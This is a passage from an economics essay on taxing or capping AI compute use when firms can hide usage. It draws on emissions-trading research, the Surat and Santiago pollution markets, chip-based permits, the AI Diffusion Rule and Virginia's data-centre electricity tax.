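Malik proves that cheating lowers the permit price whenever audits are random or depend only on the size of the violation. Under other audit rules, he cannot rule out a higher price. He also warns that in a market with few firms, one firm's cheating can change what all the others do. Suppose five firms share 350 permits and only one cheats, with a detection probability of 0.1. The cheat buys 50 permits and hides 25 units. The other four can then buy 75 permits each, the price falls to $25, and all five firms use 75 units. Total use is 25 units over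 the cap, but most of the extra computing happens at the four honest firms, where an audit would find no violation because they hold valid permits.

The example treats each firm as too small to influence the price, which is doubtful with so few firms. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, studies a market in which one dominant firm may hold permits it does not need, as firm A could have done with the sixth permit. Holding unneeded permits creates an artificial shortage, and some cheating can then benefit society by offsetting part of it. But a limit on permit holdings could ease the shortage directly, so this is a poor reason to tolerate false declarations about dangerous technology.

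### Fines that do not rise

In the example, each additional hidden unit drew a larger fine than the last. Economists often assume such fines, but governments rarely impose them. In *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, Stranlund (2007) knew of no emissions-trading scheme that had one. The American sulphur dioxide market charged a flat $2,000 (in 1990 dollars) for each ton without a permit, when permits rarely cost more than $200. Pollution taxes have had flat fines too. According to *The optimal pricing of pollution when enforcement is costly* (Stranlund, Chávez and Villena, 2009), Poland charged ten times the tax on undeclared sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, while Sweden collected only the unpaid tax on nitrogen oxides plus interest.

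With a flat fine, a firm declares either everything or nothing. If the fine is $200 for each hidden unit, hiding a unit costs an average of $200 × p, however many units the firm has already hidden. At p = 0.2 that is $40, more than the $30 tax, so the firm declares all 70 units. At p = 0.1 it is only $20, so the firm declares nothing and uses compute until the last unit is worth $20 to it, which happens at 80 units. Halving the audits did not affect use under the rising fine, but here it adds ten units.

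Stranlund and colleagues accept that declaring zero use would in practice trigger an audit, but they argue that a sensible government would never set the tax so far above the expected fine. If the government cut the tax from $30 to $20, the firm would still use 80 units but would declare them all. It would pay $1,600 in tax, the same amount it had been paying on average in fines, and the government would not have to prove anything in court.

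Stranlund makes a similar argument about permits. The leaky scheme with 70 permits and p = 0.2 led to 80 units of use, and the last hidden unit added $100 to the fine. Suppose the government instead issues 80 permits and sets a flat fine of $100 a unit. The expected fine for hiding a unit is then $20, the same as the permit price, so firms gain nothing by cheating. Use is still 80 units, with the same amount of auditing and no fines to collect. If a regulator can't hold use below 80 units, it costs less to run a cap of 80 that firms obey than a cap of 70 that they all break.

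A flat fine also limits the permit price. No firm will pay more for a permit than the fine it expects for going without one, so with a fine of $200 a unit and p = 0.1, the price cannot exceed $20. If the government issues 70 permits per firm, average use rises to 80, the same as under the tax. Weak enforcement therefore creates an unintended price ceiling, similar to those that some permit schemes include on purpose.

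How much of this applies to compute depends on whether firms that hide more use are more likely to be caught. Suppose the fine is a flat $100 per hidden unit, and each hidden unit raises the chance of detection by one percentage point. A firm that hides v units then faces an expected fine of 0.01v × 100v, or v². Hiding one more unit adds 2v to the expected fine, just as it did with the rising fine and p = 0.2, so a firm facing a $30 tax again hides 15 units and uses 70.

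Under-reporting at a known data centre probably follows this pattern, because a small understatement of utilisation looks normal and a large one does not. A secret data centre may not follow it, because once the owner has hidden the building and its power supply, running the chips harder adds little to the risk of detection, and the choice becomes all or nothing again.

### When the value of compute is uncertain

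A regulator who expects cheating can allow for it. If p = 0.2 and the aim is 70 units of use per firm, the regulator can issue 55 permits per firm instead of 70. The permit price is then $30, and each firm hides 15 units and uses 70, exactly as under the $30 tax. *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 2002) proves more generally that taxes and permits perform equally well when the regulator knows the costs and benefits of cutting back and designs the scheme with cheating in mind.

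Taxes and permits differ when those costs are uncertain. Suppose a new product makes every unit of compute worth $20 more, so that the marginal value is 120 − q. A firm facing a $30 tax per unit increases its use to 90 units. Honest firms with 70 permits each stay at 70, and the permit price rises to $50. If firms can under-report, the higher permit price makes hiding more attractive, so they meet part of the new demand with unreported compute.

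| Scheme | Use at the expected value | Use when each unit is worth $20 more |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $30 | 70 | 90 |
| 70 permits, honest firms | 70 | 70 |
| 70 permits, p = 0.2 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 55 permits, p = 0.2 | 70 | 76.7 |

Whether that escape is welcome depends on how much harm the extra use does. Suppose that at q units of use, one more unit does q − 40 dollars of harm, which is $30 at 70 units. After the rise in value, the best level of use is 80, where an extra unit is worth $40 and does $40 of harm. Use is ten units too high under the tax and ten too low under permits with honest reporting. With 55 permits and under-reporting, it is only 3.3 units too low, the smallest error of the three. If compute turns out to be worth $20 less than expected, the errors are the same size in the opposite direction.

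The slopes of value and harm are equal in this example, so Weitzman's formula ranks taxes and permits with honest reporting equally. Montero's 1999 working paper, *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, states that permits are always better in this case if enforcement is incomplete, because firms cheat more when honest reporting becomes more expensive, which makes a rigid cap somewhat flexible. Montero compares this flexibility to the permit schemes with a price ceiling and floor that Roberts and Spence proposed.

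His own model differs from the example in its details. Each firm either cuts its pollution or does not, and the regulator can find out only by visiting. Visits cost too much to make full compliance worthwhile, so the regulator inspects a random share of the firms that report compliance. A firm caught lying pays a fixed fine and must comply in the next period. In the notation of Weitzman's formula, the advantage of a tax becomes

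Δ = γ × σ² × ((2 − γ) × B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

For a tax to be better than permits, the marginal cost curve must be more than 2 − γ times as steep as the marginal benefit curve, where γ (gamma) is the share of would-be cheats that comply in any period. If φ is the chance of an inspection, γ equals φ / (1 + φ), so when inspections are rare the marginal cost curve must be nearly twice as steep. When firms can't under-report, it only has to be steeper.

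If C″ = 2, B″ = −1.5 and σ² = 36, the tax is better by $2.25 million under full enforcement. If the regulator inspects only a quarter of the firms, γ is 0.2 and Δ is −0.63, so permits are better by $630,000. As inspections become rarer, γ approaches zero and the difference between the tax and permits disappears, because almost no firms comply with either.

This does not make leakage desirable in a safety scheme. If the danger rose sharply at 75 units, only permits with honest reporting would keep use below that level after the rise in value. Use would end up closer to that level with 55 leaky permits than with the tax, but the leaky scheme would still fail when the pressure to build more was greatest.

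### When enforcement itself is uncertain

Issuing 55 permits worked because the regulator knew that p was 0.2. *Prices versus Quantities* (Hansen, Jensen and Russell, 2006) firmly favors taxes when the regulator does not know this. The paper studies fishing, where a government can charge a fee on each fish landed or issue tradable quotas, and crews can land part of the catch illegally under either system.

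Under a fee, a crew lands fish illegally until the expected fine on one more equals the fee. It then lands fish legally until the profit on one more equals the fee. The total catch depends only on the fee, which is Harford's result again. Under a quota, the crew first lands its legal share, then keeps landing fish illegally until the expected fine on one more equals the profit on it. The total therefore depends on how likely the crew thinks it is to get caught, which the government can only guess.

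In the compute example, suppose the regulator issues 55 permits because it believes p is 0.2, but p is really 0.1. Use rises to 77.5 units. Under the tax, use stays at 70, and the mistake affects only revenue.

Hansen and colleagues have some evidence that governments are this ignorant. The estimates they collected of illegal landings in five fisheries ranged from 11 to 22 percent of the catch. The uncertainty was almost as large as the estimates. For North Sea cod, the range was 10 to 30 percent. They could not test their remedy, though. An overview from 2000 that they cite found that more than 55 countries regulated fish by quantity and none by price.

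The two analyses disagree mainly because their regulators are uncertain about different things. Montero's regulator knows how well enforcement works but not what cutting back will cost, while the fisheries regulator knows the costs but not the expected fine. The way the fine is set also matters. The fishing crews face a fine that rises with the illegal catch, and they always land some fish legally. With the flat $200 fine, a drop in p from 0.2 to 0.1 raised use under the tax from 70 to 80, so a regulator who misjudged p would miss the target with a tax too.

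Hansen and colleagues point to two other assumptions that might not hold. One is that crews expect the same fines under a fee as under a quota. *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities* examines what happens if governments enforce quotas more strictly than taxes, as people often argue they would in international agreements. In that case, comparing slopes alone can lead to the wrong choice of instrument. The other assumption is that crews don't try to avoid discovery. AI companies might well try to, for instance by dividing work among cloud providers in several countries.

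A compute regulator would at first be uncertain about both how often hidden computing is detected and how much compute is worth. No audit records exist for estimating the detection rate, which favours a tax in the early years, provided that firms declare at least part of their use. The regulator would gradually learn the detection rate from experience. It would learn less about the value of compute, which new algorithms and products keep changing, so Montero's argument for permits could become stronger over time.

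### Cheating in the laboratory

Firms that cheat successfully leave no data, so economists have turned to experiments. Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, ran 27 sessions of eight players each, using 153 students at the University of Massachusetts. In each of 12 five-minute rounds, the students earned money by producing an imaginary good and traded permits to produce it. They could also produce without permits, but they knew they had a 35 or 70 percent chance of being audited and would be fined if caught, with the fine rising for each missing permit. Murphy and Stranlund did not mention pollution to the students, in case their opinions about the environment affected their choices.

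When Murphy and Stranlund raised the expected fine from low to medium in an experiment with students, the permit price rose by 2.56 experimental dollars. Production fell by about 1.3 units per student, compared with the 1.6 that theory predicted, but only because permits became more expensive. At a given price, stricter enforcement had no detectable effect on production. This matches the model, in which a cheating firm's actual use depends on the price it faces and not directly on the audits.

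In the experiment, stricter audits directly cut each student's violations by 1.7 units, but they also raised the permit price, which gave students a new reason to cheat and added back 0.3 units. The net fall of 1.4 was close to the predicted 1.5, although both effects were much smaller than theory had predicted. Similarly, if a regulator concentrates on a few companies and they respond by buying permits, the price rises and the companies it is not watching have more to gain from cheating.

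Other results fit the model less well. Students held enough permits in 27 percent of cases, although the model predicted that they would always cheat a little. Those who needed to buy permits cheated by nearly a full unit more than those with permits to sell, even though the initial allocation should have made no difference. If companies behaved the same way, start-ups that received no free permits would be the most likely to under-report.

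The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that heavy fines can replace frequent audits. Murphy and Stranlund found no statistically significant difference between frequent audits with light fines and rare audits with heavy fines when the expected fine was the same. But they ran each combination only three times, and when permits were scarce, the average price was 9.61 with frequent audits and 13.26 with rare ones.

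Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights*, used the same game in 36 sessions with 176 students. They added enforcement strong enough to make honest reporting the most profitable choice, and ran further sessions in which each student had a fixed limit and could not trade. Under fixed limits, the students who earned most from production cheated most and responded most to enforcement. With trading, they cheated no more than the others, because hiding a unit saves every firm the same permit price, whereas exceeding a fixed limit by a unit gains each firm whatever that unit is worth to it. A regulator of tradable permits therefore has less reason to single out the firms with the most profitable uses for compute.

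Neither experiment included a tax, so neither tests the prediction that weak audits leave taxed use unchanged. Students playing for about $14 are also only a rough guide to how a company would behave when it could lose a race worth billions.

### A pollution market in Surat

The best field evidence comes from Surat, a city in the Indian state of Gujarat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to set up a market for particulate matter, the soot and dust in factory smoke. The regulator required 318 large coal-burning plants to install continuous monitors. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 of them to the market. The other 156 stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in their smoke and relied on occasional inspections.

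The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the Covid-19 lockdown. The regulator gave away 80 percent of the permits and offered the rest at auction. Permits expired at the end of each period, and no plant could hold more than 1.5 times its initial allocation or 3 percent of the total, whichever was greater.

Each plant paid a deposit in advance, 200,000 rupees in most cases. The regulator deducted 200 rupees for every kilogram the plant's permits did not cover, while bids for permits averaged under 13 rupees a kilogram in the first period. A plant could not avoid these deductions by switching off its monitor, because the regulator filled the gap with an estimate that became harsher as more data went missing.

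The fine was flat and far above the permit price, and the monitor was nearly always on, so the model predicts almost complete honesty. Plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. They emitted 20 to 30 percent less than plants outside it, and Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading cut the cost of controlling a given amount of pollution by 11 percent. The regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, so enforcement was visible from the start. Gujarat has since begun to set up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, and Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

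Before the trial, only 66 percent of plants had met the old standard, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 99 percent. The old standard limited the concentration of particulates during a visit, while the permits covered their total weight. Emissions also fell partly because of the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the old rules and was lowered by the regulator in steps from 280 to 170 tons a month. The 99 percent compares permits with what the monitors recorded, so it cannot be used to tell whether anyone tampered with a monitor.

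In an earlier trial without the market, the monitors had no effect on emissions. Under the old rules, only samples that an inspector took in person could justify a penalty, so a plant could send the regulator continuous proof of its violations without risking a penalty. The Indian result suggests that giving cloud companies' machine logs to a compute regulator would change little unless the law also let the regulator use them to charge firms. The rule for missing data would be easy to apply to compute, since a regulator could bill a firm that lost its logs as if its chips had run at nearly full speed.

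The Surat regulator lowered its cap partly because permits were cheap, which it took as a sign that plants could cut pollution at little cost. That was a reasonable inference because the monitors worked. In a compute market without working monitors, a low price might instead mean that firms were hiding their use. In the example with p = 0.2, a regulator who saw permits selling for $20 and cut the supply from 70 to 55 per firm would reduce each firm's actual use by only 10 units, because each firm would hide another five.

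## Can permits be tied to chips if only capacity is visible?

A regulator that cannot trust firms to declare their compute use could issue permits for chips instead. A firm would need a permit for each chip it owned, and inspectors could check by counting the chips. The firm would not have to report its operations, so it would gain nothing by under-reporting them. The permits would also cap use, since no fleet can exceed its capacity. But a chip running at 20 percent of its peak speed would need the same permit as one running at 60 percent.

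Economists have studied a similar problem in cities with many small boilers, where officials can inspect the equipment but cannot tell how much each owner runs it. Montero (2005) asks whether a permit market can still work under these conditions in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*. He studies air pollution, so applying his results to chips is an analogy.

### A permit for what the inspector can see

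In Montero's model, a plant's emissions depend on its equipment and its output:

emissions = (1 − x) × q

In this section, q is the plant's output rather than compute use, and x is the share of pollution its equipment removes. A plant that makes 100 units with equipment that removes 40 percent of the pollution emits 60 units. The regulator can learn x by inspecting the equipment, but it cannot observe output or emissions, and the plant's operator would lie about output whenever that was profitable.

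The regulator therefore assumes the same output, q̃, for every plant and requires each to hold (1 − x) × q̃ permits. If the assumed output is 100, the plant in the example needs 60 permits whether it makes 50 units or 150. Plants can trade permits at a market price, R.

Each plant's costs are

cost = (c/2)q² + βq + (k/2)x² + γx + vxq

Plants differ in β (beta) and γ (gamma), which only they know. A high β makes production expensive, and a high γ makes cleaning up expensive. The constants c and k determine how quickly those costs rise. The last term links production and cleanup. If v is positive, cleaner equipment makes each unit of output more expensive, so a plant that cleans up produces less. If v is negative, it produces more, as might happen when it switches to a cleaner and cheaper fuel.

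A plant that sells its output at a price P makes the most profit when

P = cq + β + vx

Rq̃ = kx + γ + vq

The permit price does not appear in the first equation, which determines output. A plant that makes another unit pollutes more but needs no extra permit. If permits covered actual emissions, the equation would also include a cost of R × (1 − x) for each unit. Montero shows that the regulator could not reach the ideal outcome even if it knew every plant's costs, because a rule based only on equipment cannot control both equipment and output.

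### When trading increases pollution

The traditional alternative is a uniform standard, which requires all plants to install equally clean equipment. Permits let plants that can clean up cheaply do more of the cleanup, so permits never cost the industry more than the standard. But permits can lead to higher emissions, because their fixed number limits assumed rather than actual emissions.

An earlier version of the analysis, Montero (2002), in *Trading quasi-emission permits*, contains a compact formula for the comparison:

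advantage of permits = (ck − v²)/(2c) × Var(x) + h × Cov(x, q)

The first term is the money that trading saves. It grows with the variance Var(x), which measures how much equipment differs between plants under the permit scheme. The second term is the change in damage, where h is the harm from one unit of emissions. The covariance Cov(x, q) is negative if cleaner plants tend to produce less than others. Trading then puts the best equipment where it prevents the least pollution, and total emissions are higher than under the standard.

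Permits can lead to more pollution than a uniform standard in two ways. The plants that produce most may find it expensive to clean up, so they buy permits from plants that produce little. Or cleaning up may raise production costs (a positive v), so that clean plants cut their output while dirty ones keep running. A uniform standard can be better than permits only if at least one of these conditions holds, and even then the savings from trading may outweigh the extra damage.

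Montero gives three numerical examples. The table uses the paper's equations to split his results into savings and damage. For scale, total welfare under the standard alone is between 80 and 124 in the same units.

| Low-cost producers | Effect of cleaning up on output | Money saved by trading | Extra damage from trading | Permits compared with standard | Gain from combining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
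| Clean up cheaply | Raises it | 17 | −24 | +41 | 0 |
| Clean up cheaply | Lowers it | 10 | −4 | +14 | 2 |
| Find it expensive to clean up | Lowers it | 19 | 25 | −6 | 2 |

The last column shows how much the regulator gains over the better of the two policies by letting plants trade permits and also setting a minimum standard for equipment. A well-designed combination cannot do worse than either policy alone, because the regulator can set the minimum at zero. But it often does no better than permits alone. Suppose the plants with the highest cleaning costs also have the highest production costs. A mild standard would affect those plants first, and they would have to buy expensive equipment that prevented little pollution, since they produce little. A standard is more useful when the plants that would otherwise clean the least produce the most.

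### Santiago's boilers

Santiago, Chile, set up a market of this kind in 1992. It covered about 600 industrial boilers, ovens and large heaters, which were too small to justify continuous monitors. *A Market-Based Environmental Policy Experiment in Chile* (Montero, Sanchez and Katz, 2002) describes how officials calculated the permits each source needed. Once a year, they measured the concentration of particulates in its smoke and the maximum flow of gas through its chimney. They multiplied the two to get its maximum hourly emissions, then assumed it ran 24 hours a day. A boiler with 50 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of smoke and a maximum flow of 5,000 cubic metres an hour could emit 6 kilograms a day, so it needed six permits, even if its owner lit it only in the mornings.

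Santiago gave existing sources free permanent permits based on their maximum flow and a concentration of 56 milligrams. These permits totaled 64 percent of the sources' earlier emissions capacity. New sources had to buy permits from existing ones. Santiago also set a standard that required every source to keep its concentration below 112 milligrams.

Santiago's free permits helped officials find pollution sources they had missed. The 1993 register left out 85 that had been operating, and most of their owners came forward to claim permits. Free permits for registered chips might encourage owners to declare them in the same way. They could also attract false claims, so a regulator would need to check each claim. Of the 563 sources the Santiago register listed as entitled to permits, only 415 turned out to be eligible.

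Owners reported their operating hours separately. Montero sees no reason for them to have lied, because the hours did not affect how many permits they needed. In 1999, sources ran 54 percent of the year on average, but some hardly ran and others ran all year. With so much variation, trading could easily have raised emissions.

Montero tested this with data on 407 sources from 1996 to 1999. Sources that had run the most before the scheme tended to clean up less, which raised emissions. But sources that cleaned up more then ran more than the others, which lowered emissions. A cut of 10 percentage points in a source's emission rate was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 2.6 points in its utilisation. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so he concluded that emissions were about the same as they would have been under a uniform standard, at a lower cost.

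He later reported a less favourable result. A footnote in the 2005 article cites his companion study, *Tradable Permits with Incomplete Monitoring*, as evidence of higher emissions as well as cost savings. The cost savings therefore look more certain than the effect on pollution.

Santiago is also a weak test because the permits soon stopped constraining most owners. Officials barely enforced the permit rules before 1997. Cheap natural gas then arrived from Argentina, and many owners switched to it. Montero and colleagues compared owners in the scheme with owners of smaller sources outside it and found that the scheme had almost no effect on the decision to switch. By 1999, the sources in the scheme needed permits for only about 1,665 kilograms a day, but permits for almost 4,100 were available.

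*Tradable Permits in Developing Countries* (Coria and Sterner, 2010) covers the programme until 2007. It attributes part of the surplus to the assumption that boilers ran all day, when the average was 17.5 hours. The authorities later reduced the allocation twice. Despite the surplus, 46 percent of sources held too few permits in 1997, and 27 percent still did in 2007. Penalties were unclear, and officials took an average of 20.5 months to approve a trade. A boiler that could burn two fuels needed enough permits for the dirtier one, so its owner saved no permits by burning the cleaner one. Chip permits would have a similar flaw, because an owner that ran its chips lightly would need as many permits as if it ran them at full speed.

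### Two firms with 50,000 chips each

Suppose two firms each own 50,000 identical chips and hold a permit for each. The first runs its chips at 30 percent of peak speed and the second at 60 percent. The first firm's chips do as much work as 15,000 chips at full speed, and the second's do as much as 30,000, for a total of 45,000.

The first firm sells 20,000 chips and their permits to the second. Permitted capacity is still 100,000 chips. If neither firm changes its utilisation, the first now does the work of 9,000 full-speed chips and the second the work of 42,000. The total is 51,000, which is 13 percent more than before, even though neither firm has broken a rule or hidden anything.

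Permits would probably often move to firms that keep their chips busy, because a permit costs the same for a busy chip as for an idle one, and these firms can usually earn more from each chip. But a company that answers customers' questions may need chips that sit idle at night to meet daytime demand, and it might outbid a firm whose chips are busier but do less valuable work.

The effect on total use depends on how hard each firm runs its chips after the sale.

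| After the sale | First firm, 30,000 chips | Second firm, 70,000 chips | Total use, in full-speed chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes its utilisation | 30% | 60% | 51,000 | +13% |
| First firm fits its old workload onto fewer chips | 50% | 60% | 57,000 | +27% |
| Second firm has less work for its extra chips | 30% | 50% | 44,000 | −2% |

The second row is the most worrying case for a regulator, and the permit price makes that case more likely because the first firm can schedule its work more tightly, do as much as before, and have 20,000 permits left to sell.

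A ban on trading would prevent the transfer, but each firm could still use more of its own chips' capacity. If both used 60 percent, their total use would rise to 60,000 without any trades.

### No price on the next operation

A tax on chips has the same weakness as permits tied to chips. Montero notes in his 2004 survey that the usual equivalence between taxes and permits also holds when both apply to assumed emissions. Like the permit price in his output equation, a chip tax does not change the cost of using a chip a little more.

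Suppose the government charges $3,000 a year for each chip. An owner that runs its chips at 30 percent of capacity pays $10,000 for every full-speed chip-year of work, while an owner at 60 percent pays $5,000. If the first owner doubles its utilisation, its tax bill stays the same, and the extra operations cost it little more than electricity. If the government instead taxed actual use at $10,000 per full-speed chip-year, doubling utilisation would add $3,000 per chip to the owner's annual bill.

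The chip tax also rewards owners for running their chips harder. An owner that needs the work of 30,000 full-speed chips could use 100,000 chips at 30 percent or 50,000 at 60 percent. The smaller fleet would perform the same number of operations and save the owner $150 million a year in tax. AI chips are expensive, so most owners already have a strong reason to keep them busy, and a modest tax might not add much to it.

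The tax still affects an owner that is already running its chips as hard as it can, because it needs more chips to perform more operations. If 60 percent is the practical limit, the tax adds $5,000 to the cost of each further full-speed chip-year. A chip tax therefore discourages firms from expanding their fleets, but has little effect on firms with spare capacity. It may suit a government that wants to slow the growth of computing over several years, but would do little for one that needs to cut use this year.

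### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to capping AI capacity in much of the world. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited how many advanced chips companies could export to most countries.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so uncertainty about precision would not have mattered. A fast chip also used up more of a quota than a slow one.

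Most countries would have had a quota of 790 million points through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and could have doubled it through an agreement with Washington. The United States and 18 close allies would have had no quota, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained largely barred. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer would not have counted towards the quota. Companies that met security requirements could have applied for separate, much larger allowances.

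The quota would have limited use only loosely. In a hundred days, 50,000 H100s perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations at 20 percent utilisation and 2.6 × 10^26 at 60 percent. Depending on utilisation, the same quota could be too small for a training run of 10^26 operations or large enough for two. The exemption for small orders would have loosened the limit further, since thirty buyers ordering 1,700 chips each could have imported more in a year than the entire quota.

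The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. The department promised a replacement but turned first to agreements with individual governments and case-by-case licences. A rule it issued in January 2026 did limit quantities, but only for China. Exports of an eligible chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. That limit grows with American sales and, like the earlier quotas, does not restrict how hard buyers run the chips.

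### Correcting for utilisation

Montero shows that assuming round-the-clock operation did not protect Santiago against higher emissions, although officials there thought it would. A single assumed rate only changes the units. If a regulator assumes that all chips run at 50 percent instead of 100 percent, each chip needs half a permit, but the regulator can offset this by issuing half as many permits.

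Different permit rates for different groups can help. Suppose the regulator knows the two firms' approximate utilisation and requires 0.3 permits per chip from the first and 0.6 from the second. When the first firm gives up 20,000 chips, it frees 6,000 permits, which are enough for only 10,000 chips at the second firm. If utilisation does not change, total use stays at 45,000.

Montero works out the best rates for two groups of plants in an appendix to the 2002 paper. The group with lower production costs, which therefore produces more, should have the higher assumed output. If cleaning up doesn't affect output, his equations imply that the rates should be proportional to each group's usual output. In the 2005 article, he suggests that Santiago might use separate rates if it brought diesel buses into the market.

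AI chips are harder to tell apart by use than boilers and buses. The same chip can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and a cloud company may rent it to a different customer each week. A firm with 50,000 chips in the 30 percent group would hold permits for only 15,000 full-speed chips, but if it secretly ran its chips at 60 percent, it would do the work of 30,000. Firms would therefore try to get into the low-use group, perhaps by holding chips through a subsidiary.

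Charges that vary by type of owner have the same strengths and weaknesses. If low-use owners paid $3,000 a chip and high-use owners paid $6,000, both groups would pay $10,000 on average for each full-speed chip-year. This would be fairer than a flat charge and would remove the advantage that busy owners have when they expand. But additional operations on an existing chip would still be untaxed.

The regulator could instead charge every owner as if its chips ran at 60 percent of full speed, and refund owners that proved they used less. The pollution market in Surat treated missing data in a similar way. At $10,000 per full-speed chip-year, an owner would pay $6,000 a chip by default, or $3,000 if it showed that its chips ran at 30 percent. Owners that claimed refunds would pay for each extra operation, up to the assumed rate. The scheme would give most firms a reason to install meters, but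 it would work only if the regulator could detect false readings.

A regulator could combine permits with a standard that limits how many chips each firm may hold. With a limit of 60,000 chips in the two-firm example, the second firm could buy permits for only 10,000 more, and total use would rise by 7 percent instead of 13. Montero suggests a similar rule for markets in which permits might move to the most harmful sources, where firms could trade freely but none could emit more than a set amount. The limit helps in the example because the firm that wants more chips also runs them hardest. If buyers instead needed spare capacity for busy periods, the limit would prevent useful trades without reducing total use. Firms might also try to avoid the limit by splitting into separate companies.

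A regulator that wants a dependable ceiling on use can base the number of permits on the highest utilisation it thinks firms could achieve. To keep total use below 45,000 full-speed chips when fleets can reach 60 percent utilisation, it could permit no more than 75,000 chips. If average utilisation stayed at 45 percent, firms would use the equivalent of only 33,750 full-speed chips, a quarter less than the regulator would allow. A safety regulator might accept that loss, but an energy regulator probably would not. The regulator would also need to revise the number of permits regularly, because better software could raise achievable utilisation. At 70 percent, the same 75,000 chips would be equivalent to 52,500 running at full speed.

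## Can electricity, tokens or cloud bills be taxed instead of compute use?

A tax on chips costs the same however much a firm uses them. Electricity use, cloud bills and token sales all tend to rise with use, and companies already record them to bill their customers. A government could tax one of these as a stand-in for actual use. But firms can often reduce the recorded amount without computing any less, and most of these stand-ins miss some kinds of use.

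Legislators have so far preferred proxies for compute use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes and fees for local, state and federal governments in the United States without recommending one. The options include taxes on data centres' electricity and gross receipts, cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, but not a tax on computing operations.

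| Stand-in base | Who measures it | How closely it follows actual use | A lawful way to shrink it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities | Fairly closely for one type of chip, loosely across types | Buy more efficient chips | Training, internal use and sales, plus computing unrelated to AI |
| Cloud spending | Cloud companies | Loosely, because bills cover access to chips | Buy chips instead of renting them | Training and inference on rented chips |
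| Chips at purchase or import | Sellers and customs officers | Hardly at all | Run each chip harder | All uses, at one flat charge |
| Tokens sold | AI companies | Loosely, because operations per token vary | Fit more text into each token | Inference for customers only |

### Electricity

Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity since July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) calls the tax unprecedented. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) until the end of June 2028. The tax covers facilities with at least one megawatt of power and cooling equipment, except those that mainly provide internet access or communications. Utilities add it to the customer's bill, and their regulator, the State Corporation Commission, collects it. Operators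 that generate their own power pay the same rate but report their own usage, which state agencies check.

Taxing metered electricity removes the easiest way to cheat, which is to underreport compute use. A fleet owner who ran 100,000 chips at 40 percent of peak but declared 30 percent would gain nothing, because the tax does not depend on declared operations. The tax also covers training runs and internal research that never produce an invoice.

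Electricity use still tracks operations imperfectly, because idle chips also draw power. Suppose a chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle. A chip that is busy half the time averages 0.85 kilowatts, so it uses 65 percent of the power of a constantly busy chip to do 50 percent of the work, and its owner pays more tax per operation. But each hour switched from idle to busy adds 0.9 kWh, so an electricity tax, unlike a chip tax, rises when an existing chip is used more.

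Gains in chip efficiency are a bigger problem for a government that wants to limit compute. As chips improve, each operation uses less electricity and is taxed less, so the regulator would have to keep raising the rate. Bornstein and Bedi's power-based allowances also restrict each operation less as chips improve.

Virginia's rate is too low to restrain much computing. An H100 that draws 1.3 kilowatts incurs about 1.4 cents of tax an hour, or 0.7 percent of the price if it rents for $2 an hour. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have suggested a tax of $0.052 per kWh for AI data centres. That is almost five times Virginia's rate, but it would still add only about 7 cents an hour. A government would have to charge about 35 cents per kWh to match a tax of $10,000 per full-speed chip-year on chips running at 40 percent utilisation. It would also have to charge every bank and video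 service with a large data centre the same rate, or find a way to separate their computing from AI.

Faivre and Cen think that separating AI-related electricity use from other use would be much harder than reading the meter. A search engine's results can indirectly generate data that companies use to train AI models, so it is unclear whether the electricity behind them counts as AI-related. They also point out that taxing reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand, while taxing consumption encourages lower demand. Ohio already has a charge on reserved capacity, though it is a utility tariff, not a tax. Large data centres there must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years. An operator that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60 can therefore use another 25 without a higher capacity charge.

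Virginia's law has an unusual feature that weakens the tax as consumption grows. The state may keep no more than $600 million a year for its general fund. It refunds the rest to operators, after administrative costs, in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kWh, data centres reach the limit when they use about 54.5 billion kWh. Beyond that point, leaving out administrative costs,

an operator's net tax = $600 million × its electricity use / all data centres' electricity use

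Above the limit, the tax is a fixed sum that operators divide among themselves, so the industry as a whole pays nothing extra when use rises. If total use were 60 billion kWh, the average net rate would be 1 cent per kWh. An operator with a fifth of the total would pay only about 0.8 cents for one more kWh, because the extra use would slightly lower the rate on the rest of its use.

Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the revenue could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The limit has the advantage of largely removing that stake, but only once revenue reaches $600 million.

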